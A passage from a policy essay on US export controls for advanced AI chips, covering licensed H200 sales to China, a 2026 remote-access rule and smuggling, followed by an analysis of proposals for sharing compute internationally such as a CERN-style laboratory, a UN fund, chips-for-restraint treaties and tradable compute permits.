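This is hard to reconcile with a November Reuters report, cited in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold them all for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000. Most of them had probably not yet counted as sales in that quarter, or the number is wrong.

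On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed data-centre chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume. Licensed chips can therefore go undelivered because the buyer's government objects or the seller changes its mind. The number of chips that arrived is the useful figure for judging proliferation, but BIS does not routinely publish it.

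### Remote access and five more countries

The January policy kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' purchases outside China, but those companies could still rent chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict such rentals. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100-equivalents.

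The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. For example, a Malaysian cloud company that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would need a licence before renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. If it was already renting them out when the rule came in, it would have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing access to further chips. Renting 500 to the same developer would stay below the threshold. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so a Chinese retailer can still run its product recommendations in foreign data centres.

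The threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they could repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run in about five months, so they would still be useful to a smaller developer. The rule's success will also depend on whether BIS adds up the chips a company rents from different data centres. If a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres, it could not easily link them to train one large model, but it could serve a finished model to many users.

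Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if they report what they ship. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, as was the case under the Diffusion Rule. The American company still needs a licence to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

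Companies in these five countries had almost no warning before they had to apply for each purchase. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have applied worldwide. Eight months later, BIS made the rule for the five countries effective on publication and invited comments for 60 days afterwards. BIS may also add countries to the list, or use measures such as import restrictions to punish countries that tolerate evasion.

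It is unclear who within the US government decides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies very rarely announce that others wrote their rules. A company may have to ask all three bodies what "case by case" will mean in practice.

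### Evidence of diversion

Prosecutions confirm that chips are smuggled to China but don't measure the total. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). At $23,500 each, that is fewer than 7,000 chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle figure is about right, China got more advanced chips from smugglers in 2024 than had reached the mainland under American licences by August 2026.

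Licensed sales could reduce smuggling by giving honest buyers a lawful source. They could also make smuggling easier to hide, because a licensed shipment gives middlemen with valid papers a large number of chips. The *New York Times* looked for two of these middlemen. New Matrix, which BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers, was 17 months old, and its listed address in Beijing was an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records tie two of its main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on a trade blacklist in 2024. The other firm's office also appeared unused, and analysts link that firm, Maginfra, to Inspur, a blacklisted server maker.

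These findings come from a newspaper, not a court, and no one has shown that either firm diverted a chip. An empty office might belong to a shell company with a lawful purpose. But according to Anadolu Agency, all but two of Nvidia's applications listed the firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, among the companies that might install the systems. An official who had visited either address would have had good reason to delay nearly all of Nvidia's sales.

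BIS says that it reviews every application carefully, that it imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and that it hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Kessler nevertheless described his enforcement unit as overburdened at a July hearing, where he defended a request for $215 million more, according to Legis1. That would nearly double BIS's budget. New staff can do little about a known front company if BIS has stopped adding names to its export control lists. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to one such list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

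The new remote-access rule will make inspectors' work harder. An inspector can count chips in a building, but checking who rents them requires customer records, and a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. BIS reasonably expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but a data centre with unrented chips has little incentive to look closely.

### Discretion or a fixed quota

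The best argument for discretion is that a fixed rule can't reflect what officials learn. The Diffusion Rule gave Malaysia the same quota as about 150 other countries, whereas a licensing officer can refuse a suspicious buyer in Malaysia and approve a hospital there. Discretion also gives the United States something to bargain with. The UAE offered matching investment and closer security rules, and it would have had less reason to offer them if a published quota had already entitled it to chips.

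The value of these bargains depends on what the government asks for. In the Gulf, officials obtained investment and rewarded military help. For chip sales to China, they asked for a quarter of the revenue. They could also have required independent tests of any model trained on the chips, or notice of the largest training runs, but there is no sign that they did. Access to frontier compute is among the strongest tools a government has for making foreign developers accept safety oversight, and the United States has used much of that leverage for other purposes.

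Case-by-case approval also favours companies that can reach the officials in charge. Reuters reports that the January policy followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia also lobbied against the Diffusion Rule, so publishing a quota does not prevent influence. But everyone can see and challenge a published quota. If officials decide each case in private, a company can lobby over every application, and its competitors may never know.

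The Commerce Department has a further conflict because it promotes exports as well as controlling them, which will make it awkward to refuse a sale. Its American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models and services for foreign buyers, and offers diplomatic and financial support for the packages it chooses.

As a workable compromise, BIS could keep individual review but publish the limits and the results. It could state the cap per buyer, explain any exception, and report each quarter how many chips it approved for each company and how many arrived. At present, the public has to wait for a committee chairman to release such records. Companies would object that regular reports would reveal their plans, and Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and AMD's 7.7% on the day Mast released the records, though the whole market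 was down. A three-month delay would protect most commercial secrets.

### What Congress might change

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to notify Congress before advanced chips go to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block the sale. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, despite White House opposition (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

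Notifying Congress of licence applications would probably matter more than letting it block them. Mast's proposal follows the law on arms sales, which lets Congress stop a deal by passing a resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never succeeded in blocking an arms sale this way. But if members had seen the H200 applications before BIS approved them, someone might have asked about New Matrix before a newspaper did.

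Two other bills deal with enforcement. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include location verification, which would help inspectors find diverted hardware without visiting every data centre. Location checks would not reveal who was using a chip remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to the use of chips over a network. BIS has already partly achieved this by regulating shipments and data centres, but an explicit law would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to abandon.

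## Proposals for sharing compute internationally

The US government decides case by case which foreign companies may buy advanced chips, and other governments have no vote. Researchers and UN officials have proposed that countries share machines, chips or computing time under joint rules. None of the largest schemes was operating by December 2026. The UN's proposed fund had a design and a target of $3 billion, but the schemes modelled on nuclear treaties had not gone beyond written proposals.

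### One laboratory for several governments

"CERN for AI" is a loose name for a research centre that several governments would own together. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because accelerators became too expensive for any one European country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI clusters are becoming too expensive in the same way. He proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI jointly build enormous clusters and train frontier models on them.

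Each ally would bring something the United States needs. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the chip industry, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Belfield thinks these allies could threaten to build a rival project if the United States excluded them, though he considers that a poor second choice because several of them depend on American military protection.

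CERN's 25 member states pay in proportion to national income, but payment doesn't buy a fixed amount of time on the accelerator. Committees of scientists choose experiments on merit, and researchers from non-member countries, including the United States, take part. Suppose three countries with 75%, 20% and 5% of their combined national income build a 100,000-GPU cluster for $4 billion. Under CERN's rule, the country with the smallest income would pay $200 million, and its scientists could win a third of the hours on merit. If hours were allocated in proportion to payment, as they are among the countries that share EuroHPC's LUMI supercomputer, that country would get 5%.

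An AI laboratory could copy CERN's way of sharing costs, but not its policy on results. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, which for a frontier model would mean releasing the weights. Belfield accepts that AI is much more useful to armies and spies than particle physics is, and he prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. Its members fall into three tiers by how much they pay, and higher tiers get more technology and earlier deliveries. Defence ministries would accept that arrangement more readily, but it gives up open publication, the feature of CERN that most helps poorer members.

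The members would also have to decide who holds the finished model. If the laboratory kept the weights and members used the model remotely, the others could cut off any member that broke the rules. CERN kept the collider when it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. But the country that hosted the computers could cut off everyone else, as the United States did with Fable. Giving every member a copy would prevent that, but a spy would have more places to steal one from. A third option is to split control, so that the chips run only when several governments approve the job with cryptographic keys. Engineers have not yet built this into frontier chips, so it can't be the basis of an agreement soon.

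Belfield compares allied, private and purely national projects. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one for legitimacy depends on who is judging. Several democracies are more accountable than one company, but a government in Africa or South Asia would still have no say.

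His argument from cost also looks weaker than it did in 2024. He expected clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, a sum companies could pay only by risking everything. Yet the largest cloud and internet companies spent $60 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in a single quarter of 2026. Governments may still want a joint project for the sake of control, but companies don't seem to need government money.

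No CERN-style AI project had begun by December 2026. Belfield reported that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research modelled on CERN. The gigafactory plan that followed is far smaller, with most of its capacity sold commercially.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a race for supremacy is misguided and that the two governments should instead back a single laboratory, the best in the world. Belfield, whose proposal excludes China, considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage. He is probably right about feasibility, since the two governments can't yet agree on sales of H200 chips. But an allied laboratory without China would leave the most dangerous rivalry in place, and might make it worse.

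### Machine time for poorer countries

The UN's proposals concern much smaller amounts of compute. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop frontier models. It recommends a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1–3 billion, to help countries in the lowest tier reach the next one within two to four years. The money would pay for skills, data, models and a minimum level of compute.

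At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News (2026)). The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Split equally among them, $3 billion comes to $33 million each. If each country spent a quarter of that on compute, it could rent about 80 H100s for four years at November's price. Universities and hospitals could use a cluster of that size to adapt existing models, but it would be too small to train a frontier model.

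Contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The UN cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, though that amount took nearly two decades to raise and is less than the AI fund's initial target.

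| Scheme | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Target set; contributions voluntary |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | A summit resolved to create it in 2025 |
| French commission's fund for public-interest AI | €500 million | Proposed for the 2025 Paris summit |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Pledged in 2024 |

The last two rows come from Belfield and from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI paper. The sums aren't directly comparable because most cover much more than compute. The UN also warns that the source of the money was unclear in several recent announcements.

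Meetings and networks have progressed further than funding. Guterres said at the Delhi summit that countries had answered his call to form a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, according to South Asian Herald (2026). The United Nations' progress page *Objective 5.9* lists the financing task as completed because the Secretary-General has submitted his report. In July 2026 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, 2026).

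Regional lenders may move sooner. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). As with the European gigafactories, the partners hope to raise most of the money from others.

Dennis and colleagues compare two ways to share compute itself. Several governments could pool machines and admit users by agreed criteria, or a donor could subsidise cloud time for chosen developers. Cloud time needs no building or power station in the recipient country, and the donor can increase or withdraw it. A government that wants independence would see the power to withdraw it as a serious defect, so the UN favours some local compute, supplemented by cloud time. This division is sensible because a local cluster of 80 chips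 adds little danger, and the larger, riskier quantities would stay where an operator can monitor them.

Countries often need other things before they need chips. Dennis and colleagues note that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and that compute is of limited use without engineers and data. India's half-empty GPU portal suggests that compute can also go unused in a country with far more engineers. A fund that measured success by chips delivered could supply hardware that sits idle, so the UN's suggestion of paying in stages, as countries reach agreed milestones, is a good one.

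### Chips in return for restraint

Other proposals would make access to compute a reward for safety. The precedent is the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't making weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear exports only to countries that accept those inspections.

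Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to play the first role and a Secure Chips Agreement to play the second. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, combines safety rules, shared benefits and export controls in one package. The two plans are close enough to describe as a single bargain:

1. Each member passes laws that require frontier developers to test and secure their models.
2. An international body sets common standards and checks compliance, through its own experts and through members' reviews of one another.
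3. The countries that make advanced chips sell large quantities only to members that comply, and record every transfer in a register.
4. The countries that gain most from AI share the benefits with the others, as subsidised use of models, computing time, training or cash.
5. A member that breaks the rules loses its supply of new chips and its access to frontier models.

This proposal is more ambitious than the Diffusion Rule, which required no safety tests of new models. It would also let any excluded country become eligible by meeting the standards.

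The agreement is weakest after the third step. O'Keefe warns that a country could then leave and keep the chips and weights it had received. Something similar happened in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

How much compute a country keeps if it breaks a sharing agreement depends on how the compute is delivered. Suppose a country is promised 100,000 H100s and secretly wants to use them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

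| Form of delivery | What the country keeps if it defects | Time needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| All chips at once | 100,000 chips | 29 days |
| 10,000 chips a quarter, with a break after two deliveries | 20,000 chips | 146 days |
| All chips, each needing a new digital licence every week | Working chips for at most a week | Stops about a quarter of the way through |
| Remote access only | No chips | Supplier can stop it at once |

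A monthly licence would be almost useless here, because the country could finish the run just before the licence expired. The licence would also have to be hard to forge. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-funded government.

Belfield replies that chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon goes out of date and a country that loses its supply falls behind. This is true of competition at the frontier, where a country that matched OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 and then received no new chips would have had 6% as much as OpenAI two years later. But a cluster that could train a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon can still do so once rivals have better chips, and better training methods will let it do more. Withholding new chips is therefore a poor punishment for a government that already has enough chips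 to do harm, though it is a good one for a government that wants to lead.

Inspections can close part of this gap, but they take time to develop. The IAEA didn't settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. Belfield suggests starting with a register of chip transfers, most of which six large companies could fill in, followed by random audits. Neither requires new hardware, and random audits could work well because a frontier cluster needs so many chips that hiding them all would be difficult.

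The countries that control supply are the hardest to punish. Other members could expel the United States, but it would still have Nvidia's chips. O'Keefe recognises that a government may be lenient with its own leading developers, or build frontier systems itself. The bargain would then bind importers much more tightly than exporters, much as critics have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds non-nuclear states more tightly than nuclear ones.

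Neither plan was close to adoption in late 2026. Either would probably need the United States, because its companies design most of the chips. The United States has so far used its control of chips mainly for other purposes, and in September President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

### What a fuel bank for compute could do

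The nuclear fuel bank addresses a different risk, that a supplier will cut off a country for political reasons. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, with room for 90 tonnes, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for it, a third from a private charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A country that has accepted full inspections can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply fails and it can't buy fuel elsewhere.

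The bank gives buyers less reason to enrich uranium themselves but doesn't require them to promise never to do so, which made it acceptable to countries that would have refused a ban. Its criteria are fixed in advance, so a customer doesn't have to win a political vote in the middle of a crisis.

A compute bank could protect countries against another Fable shutdown. At November's rental prices, $150 million would pay for about 5,800 H100s for a year, slightly more than Isambard-AI has. The bank would also need stored weights for a capable open model.

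A compute bank would differ from a uranium fuel bank in two ways. First, uranium can be stored for years, but an unused GPU-hour is lost. The bank would therefore need either its own machines, which it could lend to researchers when idle, or contracts that let it take over a cloud company's capacity in an emergency. Second, a reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, which gives the supplier lasting influence, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery, so a compute bank should supply GPU-hours and keep the chips.

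### Shares under a common ceiling

Some researchers want governments to limit the total danger first and then share the compute that remains. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop any training run above an agreed number of operations. Chips would block computation beyond the limit, a global register would track the chips, and quotas could restrict how many are made. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping the compute used to run models as well as to train them.

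A stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored sites. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese and American companies had already exceeded this limit by 2024.

Any fixed limit would loosen over time, because better methods get the same result from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to have the same effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. That would work only if the experts could act without waiting for every government to ratify the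 change.

A ceiling on the size of each training run does not divide compute between countries. Moving a chip to a monitored site doesn't change its owner, and OpenAI could still perform thousands of permitted runs while a university in Kenya had yet to perform one. The ceiling would make a very large fleet of chips less valuable for training, which would help smaller developers a little. But the five American companies that own most of the world's chips would keep most of their advantage in serving customers.

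Governments need a formula for dividing chips among countries only if they limit the total number. The simplest formula would base each country's share on the chips it already has, which powerful countries would accept and others would resent. If shares were based on population instead, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would be entitled to 2.8 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used. No government with a leading AI industry is likely to agree to this. A compromise might let existing owners keep their chips and give poorer countries a larger share of new ones.

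### Permits that can be sold

Governments could issue tradable permits to use compute instead of transferring chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) borrows this idea from markets in pollution permits. Regulators usually give pollution permits away.

The first, called grandfathering, gives company *i* an allowance Aᵢ equal to a fixed fraction γ of its past use Hᵢ:

Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ

The second method, called benchmarking, multiplies the company's output by the compute an efficient company would need per unit of output. In this invented example, both methods aim to cut total use by 10%, and the benchmark is 90% of the average compute per answer.

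| | Compute used | Answers supplied | Grandfathered permits | Benchmarked permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 900 | 600 | 810 | 771 |
| Small company | 100 | 100 | 90 | 129 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 900 |

The small company needs less compute for each answer, so under benchmarking it could sell 29 permits to its larger rival. Bornstein and Bedi intend this result because they want the scheme to reward efficiency and help universities and small companies. Under grandfathering, the small company would have to cut back or buy permits, even though it was already more efficient than its rival.

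Benchmarking does not work as a safety limit, however, because it lets total compute grow indefinitely. If both companies doubled the number of answers they supplied, they would receive twice as many permits. A treaty meant to stop dangerous training would need a fixed total.

Trading would also bring back allocation by price. With a fixed total, permits would tend to flow to the company that could pay most, just as chips do now, though the sellers would at least receive the money. A poor country with more permits than chips could earn a steady income. The safety risk is that one developer could buy enough permits for an enormous run. Governments could avoid this by making permits for ordinary use tradable and keeping a separate, non-tradable limit on the size of each run. They could also adapt another method that Bornstein and Bedi describe, a deposit that the developer gets back with interest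 if its model causes no safety problems for a set period.

Bornstein and Bedi present their plan as a call to action. The plan has no regulator, cap or market, and no country has offered to host a trial.

### Does sharing slow the race or spread the danger?

Supporters of sharing often claim that it would make AI races less likely. The reasoning, as Dennis and colleagues explain it, is that a country has less reason to take risks to win if it will benefit even when it loses. But they also cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggesting that some kinds of sharing make races more likely, by giving a real chance of winning to a country that had been too far behind.

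A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. A country values winning the race at 100 and would have to spend 8 to enter. If it enters, it has a 10% chance of winning and loses any shared benefit.

| What the leader shares | Value of racing | Value of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% × 100 − 8 = 2 | 0 | Race |
| Use of finished models, worth 5 | 2 | 5 | Stay out |
| Chips worth 5, which raise the chance of winning to 15% | 15% × 100 − 8 = 7 | 5 | Race |

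The third row's assumptions favor the leader, because a country that had already received the chips would probably keep them. Sharing money or access to models is therefore more likely to slow a race than sharing hardware. The result also depends on trust, because staying out of the race is worth less than 5 to a country that doubts the leader will keep sharing after winning.

Little evidence supports the claim beyond such models. It hardly matters for most countries, because the 92 vulnerable states in the UN's count were never going to race. It matters for countries that can afford large clusters, such as India, South Korea and the Gulf states, and most of all for the United States and China. No current sharing proposal that both of those two might accept would change their calculations much.

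The opposite claim, that sharing spreads danger, also depends on how much compute is shared and in what form. Eighty H100s add little danger, since anyone can already rent enough computing time to adapt a published model. Sharing 100,000 chips outright would add much more, as the 29-day training run shows. A shared machine whose operators keep logs and check users could even reduce the danger, if researchers used it instead of unmonitored computers.

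Dennis and colleagues also raise the objection that moving resources away from the leading developers could delay inventions that would have benefited everyone. The delay from a $3 billion transfer would be too small to notice, but a much larger transfer could cause a noticeable one, although people who think frontier AI is advancing faster than safety research would count some delay as a benefit.

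### Who would vote

Developing countries have asked for a say in the rules as well as a share of the compute. At a UN Security Council session in September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo said they "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five in 2022.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", as ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports. The Dialogue produced a summary of the discussion. It didn't provide any compute, and it can't order anyone to do so.

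A body that did control compute would need a voting rule. Suppose it has ten members. Two donors pay 50% and 30% of the budget, and eight recipients pay 2.5% each.

| Rule | Existing example | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote | CERN's council | Any six members, so the recipients can outvote both donors |
| Votes roughly in proportion to contribution | International Monetary Fund | The two donors, without any recipient |
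| Separate majorities of donors and recipients | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | Both donors and at least five recipients |

CERN gives each member country one vote, which works partly because the members are fairly similar and have little to fear from one another's physics research. A country that donated frontier chips would probably leave if recipients could outvote it. Weighting votes by contribution would keep the donors, but recipients would have no more control over who gets chips than they have over American export licences.

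Requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients seems the fairest way to divide computing time, because each side needs the other's consent. The UN's plan for its AI fund partly follows this approach, with donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients on a steering committee and independent experts to assess projects. The plan does not set how many votes each group would have, so recipients should negotiate that first.

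Requiring both groups to agree before stopping a training run would be dangerous, because either could protect a favoured project until it was too late. A shared laboratory could let its chief inspector suspend any run at once and require the members to vote within, say, two weeks on whether to restart it. Governments would accept this more readily if the inspector had to publish reasons and could not come from a country with a competing project.
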